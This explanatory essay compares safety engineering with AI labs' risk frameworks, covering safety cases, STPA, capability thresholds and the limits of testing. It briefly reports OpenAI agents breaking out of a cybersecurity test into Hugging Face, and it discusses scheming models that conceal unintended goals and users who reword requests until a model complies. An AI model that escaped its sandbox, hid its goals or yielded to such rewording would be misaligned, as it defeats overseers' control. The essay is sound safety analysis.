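# How machine learning researchers received safety engineers' criticism of AI labs' risk practice

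## What do safety engineers and AI labs each mean by managing risk?

Safety engineers work to prevent accidents in systems that can kill people. They help to certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices, using methods that go back decades. AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2023 they began to publish their own rules for judging how dangerous a model is and what to do about it. Since about 2020, a number of safety engineers, and risk managers who share their outlook, have criticised how the labs judge and limit danger, and people who build or study AI models have responded. Some of the dispute is a real disagreement about danger, and some of it arises because the two professions use the word "risk" for different purposes.

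### A level crossing

A road crosses a railway line. The crossing has barriers, warning lights, a sensor that detects approaching trains and a controller that lowers the barriers when the sensor fires. The harm to avoid is a train hitting a car.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. At the crossing, it is a car standing on the rails while a train approaches. This is not yet an accident, because the driver may still get clear in time, but the designers want to keep the crossing out of that state altogether. VTT, Finland's state research centre, uses the word this way. Other engineers use it more broadly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York, follows an international standard that defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, which would include the train itself.

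Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A railway crossing on a branch line with two trains a day has the same hazard as one on a busy main line, but much less risk. A risk threshold is a stated limit on risk, past which an activity must stop or change. A railway might decide to replace any crossing with a bridge if it expects more than one death there in ten thousand years. The figure is invented, but real thresholds have this form, and someone has to estimate the risk and compare it with the limit.

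System safety is the branch of engineering that prevents accidents by analysing the whole system. For the crossing, that includes the barrier motor, the controller's software, the impatient driver, the maintenance crew and the manager who approves faster trains. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence, open to outside scrutiny, that the system is acceptably safe. Without assurance, a crossing could be safe but nobody would be able to show it.

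### What the engineers' methods produce

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. Analysts list how each part can fail, work out what the failure would do to the rest of the system, and rate the effects. The product is a table, and two of its rows might read:

If the barrier motor seizes with the barrier up, the road stays open as a train passes, so the severity is high. If a warning lamp burns out, drivers still have the barrier and a second lamp, so the severity is low.

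Analysing a system part by part works as long as the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. Nancy Leveson of MIT and her colleague John Thomas argue that software often breaks that assumption. Their *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The sensors on the spacecraft's legs normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. No part failed, but the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

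Leveson's own method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for cases like that. Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards they care about, draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers and the things they control, look for unsafe control actions, and then work out how each could come about. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. For the crossing, an analyst might write:

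A railway crossing's controller can give the command to raise the barrier after one train clears, while a second approaches on the other track. Every part works as designed, but the controller's logic tracks only one train at a time.

An FMEA of the same crossing could miss this because there is no broken part to list. On a slide from INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body, FMEA is listed under "unreliable but not unsafe" and STPA under "unsafe but not unreliable". That is a little unfair to FMEA, which would catch the seized motor. Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. This is the inventors' account of their own method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on it.

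A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its writers state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each, often as a diagram. FMEA tables and STPA findings can go in as evidence. Boiled down to two lines, the crossing's case might be:

A safety engineer might claim that the collision risk at a level crossing is as low as reasonably practicable for trains traveling at up to 90 mph on two tracks. The evidence would be timing tests showing that the barriers close before any such train arrives, and controller tests showing that they stay closed until all the trains have passed.

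The words about speed and tracks state the operational design domain, the conditions within which the claim holds. If the railway brings in faster trains, the argument no longer holds and someone has to redo it. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case begins with the design and stays in use until the system goes out of service. Under the British regulatory principle "as low as reasonably practicable", those responsible for a risk may stop reducing it once the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain. So an engineer's limit is not always a number, though the engineer still has to argue that the remaining risk falls within it.

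### Where safety cases came from, and who doubts them

The safety case originated in Britain's nuclear industry. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for weapons caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the fire led to the country's first nuclear installations act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Parliament gathered the early legislation into the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, and Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to that year. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the roots of the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still requires anyone who holds a licence under the 1965 Act to produce an adequate safety case for operations that may affect safety, and to review it periodically.

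Other industries later adopted safety cases, usually after a disaster. *Regulatory reform*, a short history by the consultancy Risktec, links the spread of safety cases across Britain and Europe to the chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976. It links their later adoption elsewhere to accidents such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

A safety case can also fail to prevent a disaster. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A recent safety case had declared the aircraft safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, explained the failure to nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the military had outsourced the safety case to the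 aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Its writers left 40% of the risks without a proper resolution, including the fatal one, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

In his 2009 review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. He wrote that military safety cases in general produced "paper safety" because they were too long and obscure, gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted.

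Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he told the nuclear engineers were "invaluable". He wanted the military to write them in-house, keep them short and rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), and the new name was one of the four it rejected.

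Leveson's objection goes deeper, because it would apply even to a carefully written safety case. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe, and people who set out to make such an argument tend to notice what supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014) thread, a discussion among practitioners, Andrew Rae summed up her worry as being that the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when it ought to be their adversary. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, was unconvinced and asked why, if the bias were so serious, it did not plague civil aviation, where engineers approve designs on the regulator's behalf. Another contributor had worked on a three-year rail project with 50 staff and had found the safety case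 a clean way to deal with the rail authority and keep track of the work as staff changed. He agreed about the bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation.

It remains unsettled whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, concede that the evidence for their value is poor. They dismiss some objections, such as the claim that engineers only write a safety case once the design is finished, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They add that the evidence for most other safety activities is no better, because almost nobody has measured their value. An engineer who tells an AI lab that safety cases have been proven elsewhere is therefore claiming more than researchers who support the method do.

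### What the labs do

Labs mostly start from what the model can do. Their basic tool is the capability evaluation, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can, for example, find and exploit a software flaw. They also use red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Labs report the results in a system card, a document released with a new model to describe its risks and what the lab did about them. Feakins and colleagues regard system cards as a start on the hazard log, the running list in which engineers track each hazard and who must deal with it.

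Above these sit the frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy (RSP), and other labs have similar documents under other names. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without stronger protection. When a model reaches one, the company promises tighter security around the model and tighter limits on its use. Nine companies state conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. (The comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a rewritten and much disputed one.)

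OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union, is an example of such a system. OpenAI considers a harm severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It sorts capabilities into tiers. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known threat. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

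Before release, OpenAI runs quick tests that stand in for these abilities. A low score can help show that a model has not reached a tier, but a high score does not prove that it has, so staff also consult outside experts and red-teamers before making what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". To be cautious, the company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also sometimes treated a model as past a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

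Outsiders can check little of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for AI companies and place the best current practice at the lowest. They argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts, and that testing a model in isolation misses the risks from how a company uses it internally and makes decisions. Several of them work for organisations that test or audit AI models and would gain from more of that work, but a system safety engineer would also make the point about testing models in isolation.

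### A limit on risk, or a test for capability

Leveson notes that certification usually depends on whether a system reduces the risk of specific losses to an acceptable level. The engineer has to show that it does, and without that evidence the system isn't certified. Under a lab framework, staff mostly check whether a model has shown a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it has. At the level crossing, this would be like timing trains on a test track and ordering barriers once one of them passed 100 mph. Speed greatly affects the danger, but nobody would have had to estimate how often a train and a car would meet.

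Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart to the labs' tiers in safety integrity levels, which engineers use to grade how dependable a protective function has to be. The likeness is only partial, because engineers assess the risk first and derive the level from it, whereas a lab bases its tier on the model's capabilities. Lawmakers have adopted the labs' approach of starting from capabilities. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, companies define their risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may add risk estimates. California's law also refers to thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

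The two meanings overlap, and a safety engineer would recognise much of what OpenAI describes. OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for most of its risk categories, that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it records why it finds the risk acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. But its section on accepting risk does not give the probability at which a 50-death incident becomes unacceptable, as a risk threshold in the engineers' sense would.

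Three groups on the machine learning side had reason to respond to the engineers, with different things at stake. Lab staff write the frameworks and run the evaluations, so the engineers are criticising their work. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Those outside the labs, at places such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, have written many of the safety cases for AI models that the York group now criticises. Product teams turn models into services and decide in practice who can use a model and which tools it can operate.

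## What did safety engineers say the labs were doing wrong?

Much of the engineers' case against the labs comes from Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety audits of nuclear power plants before she worked on AI. According to *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, Weihe's interview for a German environmental institute, she was later a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI and technical manager of the AI team at the security company Trail of Bits. Since 2024 she has been chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

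Other critics had different backgrounds. Roel Dobbe trained as a control engineer and teaches at Delft University of Technology. Deborah Raji is a computer scientist who became known for auditing commercial face recognition. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked for decades on the assurance of critical software, such as software that flies aircraft. These critics contradicted one another on some points. Some of their criticisms are factual claims about how AI systems cause harm, while others are about who may decide what a word means or how much risk is too much.

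### A model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe

In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and several co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed ways a learning system might behave that its designers did not intend. Raji and Dobbe's 2020 workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, examined real incidents and argued that the existing vocabulary explained only part of what had happened, because it left out the people and organisations around the system.

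In his 2022 chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe applied Leveson's lessons to AI. He argued that safety is a property of a whole system in use, so nobody can secure it through choices about the model alone. He said analysts also have to consider the setting, the people affected and the institutions in charge.

A level-crossing controller may pass every bench test and still be dangerous at a crossing where lorries take longer to clear the rails than its designers assumed. Language models raise the same problem, because one copy of a model might answer homework questions while an identical copy is allowed to run commands on a hospital's servers. The hazards of these two uses are very different, and testing the model alone can't reveal the difference.

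Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gave a more technical reason to look beyond individual components. Hardware breaks at random, so engineers can run a batch of relays until they wear out, calculate the average time between failures and use that number in an FMEA. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults come from its design. If two parts of a program can write to the same variable at the same moment, the fault will come back whenever the timing recurs, until someone changes the design. She argued that AI models have this second kind of fault and are even harder to analyse, so a failure rate for each part reveals little about them.

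She criticised the labs' other critics here too. Her targets included a 2020 framework for auditing AI inside companies, which Raji had co-written. She also listed Raji and Dobbe's paper among works that define safety as the prevention of failures due to accidents, alongside the Amodei paper they had criticised. Following Leveson, she thinks engineers should start from hazards, because it is often hard to say how any single failure relates to an accident. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed although no part had failed.

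In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby compared the labs' safety frameworks with the way engineers develop flight-control software. They worried that the frameworks define the system's boundary too narrowly and give too little detail about which risks are tolerable. They also thought the field lacked the theories needed to assure a model's behaviour properly. They doubted that everyday methods could provide the confidence a critical system needs, which is orders of magnitude higher than an everyday system needs.

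The core of this charge can be settled with evidence, and people inside a lab had already accepted much of it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) recounts that a team led by Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued in 2023 that evaluators concentrate on data, model design and sampling, and neglect the human and social factors that help determine whether anyone is harmed. Capability tests of a model on its own can still rule out some hazards, though they can't estimate the ones that remain. If a model can't exploit a software flaw when given every available tool, it probably won't do so in a hospital either, provided the testers got as much out of it as later users will.

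### A system can do what its makers want and still hurt people

Khlaaf's second argument is that an AI system can be aligned with human values and still be unsafe. She takes value alignment to mean designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values throughout their operation. A system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs, and safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings. What stakeholders want depends on their values, she reasons, so alignment is one kind of requirement, and safety engineers have always had to worry about harm from systems that meet their requirements.

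Khlaaf writes that AI developers have been able "to abdicate safety" by treating alignment as if it were safety. A system can do exactly what its designers and users want and still put people in danger. For example, a navigation app could find the fastest route for every driver, as intended, and in doing so send heavy traffic past a primary school. (This example is invented; Khlaaf's own is an automated car.) She also says that some developers point to the involvement of people who rate and correct a model's answers during training as proof that the system has the right values, and then overlook further safety measures.

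The strength of Khlaaf's argument depends on what "alignment" means. If it means doing what the developer or the user wants, she is right almost by definition. But many alignment researchers mean something wider, and would say that an app which endangers children isn't aligned with human values. Khlaaf anticipated this reply and argues that even when developers include avoiding harm in a system's goals, unexpected harms will still arise, as they do in other safety-critical systems built with good intentions, so someone still has to carry out a risk assessment. This is the stronger part of her argument, and investigators could test it by checking whether an ordinary hazard analysis would have predicted the harms that well-intentioned AI products have caused.

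She goes too far when she says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. By her own account, safety covers harm from a system's failure to carry out its makers' intent as well as harm from the intent itself. A model that pursues a goal its makers never chose fails in the first way. Alignment research therefore deals with one source of hazard among many, and she can fairly criticize anyone who treats it as the whole of safety.

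### Saying where a model may be used

If safety depends on the setting, the setting has to be specified. To do this, Khlaaf borrowed the operational design domain from self-driving cars. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. She proposed stating the conditions of use for AI in general, under five headings: the field of use; the people involved, from the end user to those whose data trained the model; the route a harm could take, such as the training data or the interface; protected characteristics, such as race or disability; and the assets at stake.

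An assessor picks a field of use, works through every heading, including those that seem harmless, and writes down the hazards. Each hazard gets a severity grade from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a frequency grade from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf adapted the grades from the US military's system safety standard and an earlier AI framework she wrote with OpenAI staff. In one of her examples, a program looks for skin cancer in images. If the training data underrepresent people with darker skin, the program is more likely to classify their cancers as harmless. She grades this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. The developers then make changes, grade the hazard again and repeat the process until no undesirable risk is left.

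Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a model, and her sample list has 17 fields, from law to conservation. A lab that offered one chatbot for all of them would have to do 17 assessments or tell customers which uses it had not assessed. She would regard this as normal. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle. She says nobody can evaluate the risk of a general model without stated limits on its use, because it has too many applications.

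Khlaaf acknowledges that the frequency grade is the weak point of her method. Nobody knows how to work out the probability that an AI system will fail in a given way, and she leaves the question outside the scope of her paper. A model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns. Many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, do not yet work for these models. The "probable" in her skin cancer example is therefore a judgment, although she also allows for numerical data where available. She illustrates the method with a few examples but does not test it on a real product.

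Khlaaf's employer, Trail of Bits, had a commercial interest in the subject. It released the paper as it was opening an AI assurance business, and its announcement, *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), ends by inviting organisations to get in touch. The announcement is also more optimistic than the paper about how much can be borrowed from other industries. The company wrote that applicable techniques "already exist" and need only adaptation, while Khlaaf spends several pages on those that don't transfer.

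### Old words with new meanings

Khlaaf's third charge is that AI developers took over the vocabulary of safety and security and changed what it meant. Her clearest example is red teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to test whether its staff and defences can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful answers, which the developers then use to update the model. She cites work by researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, who she says were exploring what harm a model might do, not measuring its readiness to resist an attack. Engineers would call this boundary testing or stress testing, in which testers feed a system extreme inputs to see where it breaks. She says the distinction matters because a customer who hears that a company has red-teamed its model may think the company has tested more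 than it has.

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, a colleague at AI Now, extended the charge to safety cases in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), where they call the whole practice "safety revisionism". They object, for instance, that Google DeepMind's framework describes setting a robustness target on the basis of a safety case. To an engineer this is backwards, because society, or a regulator acting for it, first decides how much risk it will accept, and the safety case then shows that the system stays within that limit. They make a similar complaint about Anthropic's proposed "affirmative case" that its models won't attempt to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, since nobody has said what would count as undermining or as a catastrophe, or how low the chance of either must be.

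Fearnley and Habli, at the University of York, tried to work out whether the word "safety" had really changed its meaning. They used the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, which is that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It later came to include milder acts, such as a single unintended slight, and new kinds of behaviour, such as online abuse.

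Fearnley and Habli started from the dominant definition in industry, which is close to the one in many engineering standards and says that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They compared this with how governments, research bodies and individual writers talk about safe AI. They found that the word had spread to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. It had also spread to milder harms affecting users' everyday mental wellbeing. They list some benefits of the change, such as developers now having to be explicit about which harms they mean, and some costs, such as feuds between research communities. They decline to judge whether the change is an improvement.

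They chose their examples without a systematic sample or a count of uses over time, so they can show that people use the word in these wider senses but not how common each sense is or when it took hold. They admit that safety science itself has other definitions. Existential risk also fits awkwardly into their scheme. They call it a new kind of harm because it includes losing the capacity to shape a worthwhile future, but everyone's death is plainly harm to human health. The bigger novelty is that the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet, so engineers have no record of failures to work from.

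Even with these weaknesses, the study complicates the charge against the labs, because several of those who widened the meaning of "safety" were governments and civil society groups. The UK government's discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit included bias and disruption to labour markets. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, asked the government for an "expansive" definition. Alondra Nelson, who led work on a White House blueprint for AI rights, argued in the journal *Science* with the philosopher Seth Lazar that making AI safe includes protecting human rights and democracy. The labs' influence is clearer in the extension of the word to existential risk. Fearnley and Habli quote Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and say that major labs explicitly link safety with such threats.

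Khlaaf widened the word too. Her 2023 severity table rates incitement, manipulation and discrimination as critical where they may lead to mental or physical harm, and one of her five headings is protected characteristics. Yet in the interview with Weihe, she criticizes the EU's AI Act for defining "systemic risk" so broadly that it combines system safety with societal, financial and economic risks, which she says need very different remedies. This practical argument is more persuasive than the claim that engineers used the word first.

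She thinks AI developers replaced one meaning of safety with another, rather than simply widening it. A lab can then report good results on alignment or capability tests and call this safety, while nobody has assessed the harm a product might do. Fearnley and Habli come closer to this complaint when they cite research on "safetywashing", which means presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety. That research concerns what benchmarks measure, so measurements can show whether it is right.

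### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The fourth charge, made by Khlaaf and Myers West, is the most political. They argue that a risk threshold should follow from risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society is willing to bear, and that AI labs and allied "AI safety" organisations have taken over both decisions. In their view, the labs and their allies justify this by pointing to an arms race with China and speculative catastrophes, and they think the result will be weaker protection in the military and in critical infrastructure.

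The safety engineers' model of good risk practice is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped invent probabilistic risk analysis. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per year for every 10,000 people, which he took to be roughly the risk people accept in daily life. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards. Engineers who work to such limits can also put numbers on safety integrity levels. These cap how often a protective function may fail when it is needed, from once in ten times at the lowest of the four levels to once in 10,000 at the highest.

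Starr also thought that people weigh harm in more than one way. They may look at the total, or at what happens to each individual, in which case disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. He believed that autocratic and military organisations lean towards the total and that democracies mix the two. In a democracy, he thought, experts should only estimate the risk, and somebody accountable to the public should decide whether to accept it. By this standard, OpenAI is making a decision that belongs to others when it judges for itself whether the risk that remains in a model is acceptable.

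It is less clear that the labs have weakened settled limits. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves write that nobody has yet agreed on appropriate risk tolerances for AI, and a consumer chatbot had no earlier limit for a lab to lower. The charge makes most sense where a model goes into a weapon, a power plant or a command centre, because standards for these do exist. Khlaaf and Myers West look for their evidence there. They say the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence, based its approach on capability evaluations and not on traditional safety practice. The task force ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also point to the Israeli military, which has used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza although the models are known to perform poorly in Arabic.

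These cases suggest that armed forces are using AI models without the scrutiny that older equipment would get. But governments and military officers made the decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West don't compare any one system's failure rate with the safety integrity level that its job would require, or trace a military decision back to a lab's framework. Proving the charge would require both.

In 2023 Khlaaf wrote that developers cannot yet quantify the failures of AI models as engineers do for control equipment. In 2025 she and Myers West criticised the labs for making claims without quantified thresholds. These positions are compatible, but together they imply that a government could set a limit and no lab could show that its model met it. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably accept this, since they say that long-established engineering principles would already rule out many AI systems for military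 use. They also reject the compromise of allowing a model wherever it does at least as well as the average person, because AI systems fail in ways that are unlike human mistakes and hard to predict.

### Which of these charges can evidence settle?

Khlaaf has kept making her case in public, and her more recent statements mix the two kinds of claim. In June 2026 she appeared on *The AI Safety Circus*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe. The podcast's makers describe the episode as being about how the industry is shrinking an established field of expertise, and they call the industry's safety benchmarks a "sham", though Khlaaf's own wording may have been more careful. Data could show whether a benchmark score predicts how much harm a product does once people use it, but not whether the industry is entitled to call such a test a safety benchmark.

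Khlaaf made a more concrete claim after OpenAI's agents escaped that summer. During a test of their hacking ability, hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she calls this a story about "OpenAI's lack of responsibility" and says that very basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" it. She adds that talk of models with their own intentions suits the company because it takes the blame away from its engineers and makes its products look powerful. An investigator could check her claim about prevention by listing the missing controls and asking whether each would have stopped the agents. Finding one escape route that ordinary precautions would have left open would be enough to disprove "perfectly prevented."

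Khlaaf and Myers West argue that borrowed terms can mislead the officials responsible for managing risk into approving a system that only looks safe. This claim could be tested by looking for an official who approved a model because a lab said it had been red-teamed, or by giving procurement staff two descriptions of the same test and seeing which they trust more. The critics offer neither kind of evidence, so for now the claim is a plausible worry.

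Starr thought experts should estimate risk and leave the decision to others. On this view, even a lab that estimated every risk correctly would have no right to decide how many deaths are acceptable. This is a claim about democracy, and no experiment can show whether labs should set their own risk thresholds.

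## Did the critics misunderstand learned systems?

The engineers' criticisms assume that methods developed for aircraft and reactors will also work for AI models, which some alignment researchers doubt. An AI model is a learned system, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote and an engineer can read. Khlaaf admitted in 2023 that this rules out many of the usual techniques but still thought safety engineering was the right field to learn from, while Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks it may be the wrong one.

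### How an AI model differs from an airliner

Shlegeris made his case in 2024 in *Buck's Shortform*, his thread of short posts that other alignment researchers read and answer. He was addressing people in AI safety who wanted labs to organise their safety work around safety cases, rather than Khlaaf or the other critics. He worried that these people were relying on a poor analogy.

The engineers of a level crossing have to deal with worn parts, design mistakes and impatient drivers, but not with anyone who studies their precautions in order to get around them. Shlegeris argued that the risks for which labs would write safety cases are different because they all involve an adversary. The adversary might be a user who wants help with a weapon and rewords the request until the model complies, or the model itself, if training has given it goals that its makers didn't intend and it conceals them.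 Alignment researchers call the second case scheming.

He knew that some engineers had tried to adapt safety cases to attackers, and cited Alexander and colleagues' review of these "security assurance cases". But he thought the work was still experimental and that experts did not generally recommend it.

Shlegeris also thought that the two fields face opposite kinds of difficulty. An airliner has a vast number of parts that engineers can test and understand individually, and the hard work is managing them all together. He saw an AI system as a fairly simple arrangement of software around a part that nobody understands, the model. An FMEA of a chatbot might have a single row, for the model doing something harmful. He didn't think information security was a good analogy either, because although it deals with attackers, he thought it too was mostly about managing complexity.

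One participant in the discussion suggested that a closer comparison was how organisations protect themselves against their own employees. A bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without knowing what the cashier is thinking.

### What Shlegeris conceded

Replying to the post, Adam Scholl agreed that nobody yet knows how to prevent AI systems from becoming adversarial, and that this makes a strong safety case hard to write. But he called this a "skill issue" rather than an inherent property of the subject, and said that gaining the skill had traditionally been the main aim of alignment research. Shlegeris accepted the point, writing that he had assumed safety work must treat AI systems as adversaries and shouldn't have ignored the possibility of a safety case that never needs to.

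This turned a claim about what AI is like into a claim about what researchers can currently do. It applies only to the hostile model, though. Malicious users will exist however well anyone aligns the model, so the half of the argument about them still held.

Scholl added that there may not be time to become as confident about very powerful AI as people usually are about a single aeroplane, which he found horrifying. Shlegeris agreed, and said this was inconsistent with how cautiously people treat aeroplanes. A further reply was that this difference is the reason to make the comparison. That is a good point, but it concerns the standard of care AI developers should have to meet, whereas Shlegeris was asking whose methods would help. Aviation could set the standard even if its methods didn't help AI developers.

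A commenter called Orpheus16 thought it shouldn't be too hard to adapt the general idea of a safety case to adversaries, and argued that forcing companies to show that risks were low would lead to more safety research and weaken the pressure to race. Shlegeris didn't dispute these benefits, but said advocates shouldn't cite standard practice as support because, as far as he knew, industries that face high-stakes adversaries do not work this way.

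Seth Herd suggested that labs start writing safety cases while it was still easy, for models like GPT-4, so that the practice would be in place by the time a dangerous model made it difficult. Shlegeris guessed that competing companies wouldn't agree to wait for a real safety case. Richard Ngo worried that a regulator with wide freedom to decide what counts as an adequate case would be easy to pressure politically. These objections and proposals concern how to use safety cases, and they would be much the same if AI models were transparent.

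### What 10,000 clean tests can show

If nobody can understand a model by looking inside it, testing has to provide most of the evidence. Arithmetic limits how much evidence testing can provide, even when there is no adversary.

Suppose a lab wants to know how often its model gives a dangerous answer. It runs the model on 10,000 requests picked at random from real use, and reviewers find no dangerous answers. If each use has an independent chance p of going wrong, the chance of 10,000 clean results is (1 − p)^10,000. When p is 3 in 10,000, this is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the lab can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. In general, n clean tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

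If people use the model 10 million times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number could be zero, but these tests can't distinguish zero from 3,000. To bring the upper limit down to one dangerous answer a day, the lab would need 30 million clean tests.

Safety engineers already knew from their own field that a failure-free record is limited evidence of future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). To that observer, a program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000.

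For critical equipment on civil aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini quote an estimate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An observer with no other information would need to see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure before giving even odds to another billion.

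The same formula works for the chatbot if uses replace hours. After 10,000 tests without a dangerous answer, there is an even chance that the first one will come within the next 10,000 uses. At 10 million uses a day, 10,000 uses take less than a minute and a half.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could validate such extreme reliability. Longer debugging has diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In the military-style command and control system whose records they analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. A good record with the same development method doesn't add much either. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next project succeeds is 11 in 12, which is far too low for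 a flight-control system. They thought combining different kinds of evidence would help, but not enough. They concluded that nobody had a way to do this for complex software.

They were writing about programs in which an engineer can read every line. The limit on testing therefore doesn't come from the opacity of AI models, and an engineer who knows the limit hasn't misunderstood those models. Opacity does remove the other evidence that engineers use to justify more confidence than the tests alone would allow, such as the simplicity of a design or its close resemblance to one that has already worked.

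The profession has never agreed on what to do about this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, a widely used standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the strictest safety level, while another part recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their 1993 paper and reported that some experts they respected were "dead set against" putting probabilities on design faults at all. Others cited the 1993 paper to defend certifying aircraft software without such numbers.

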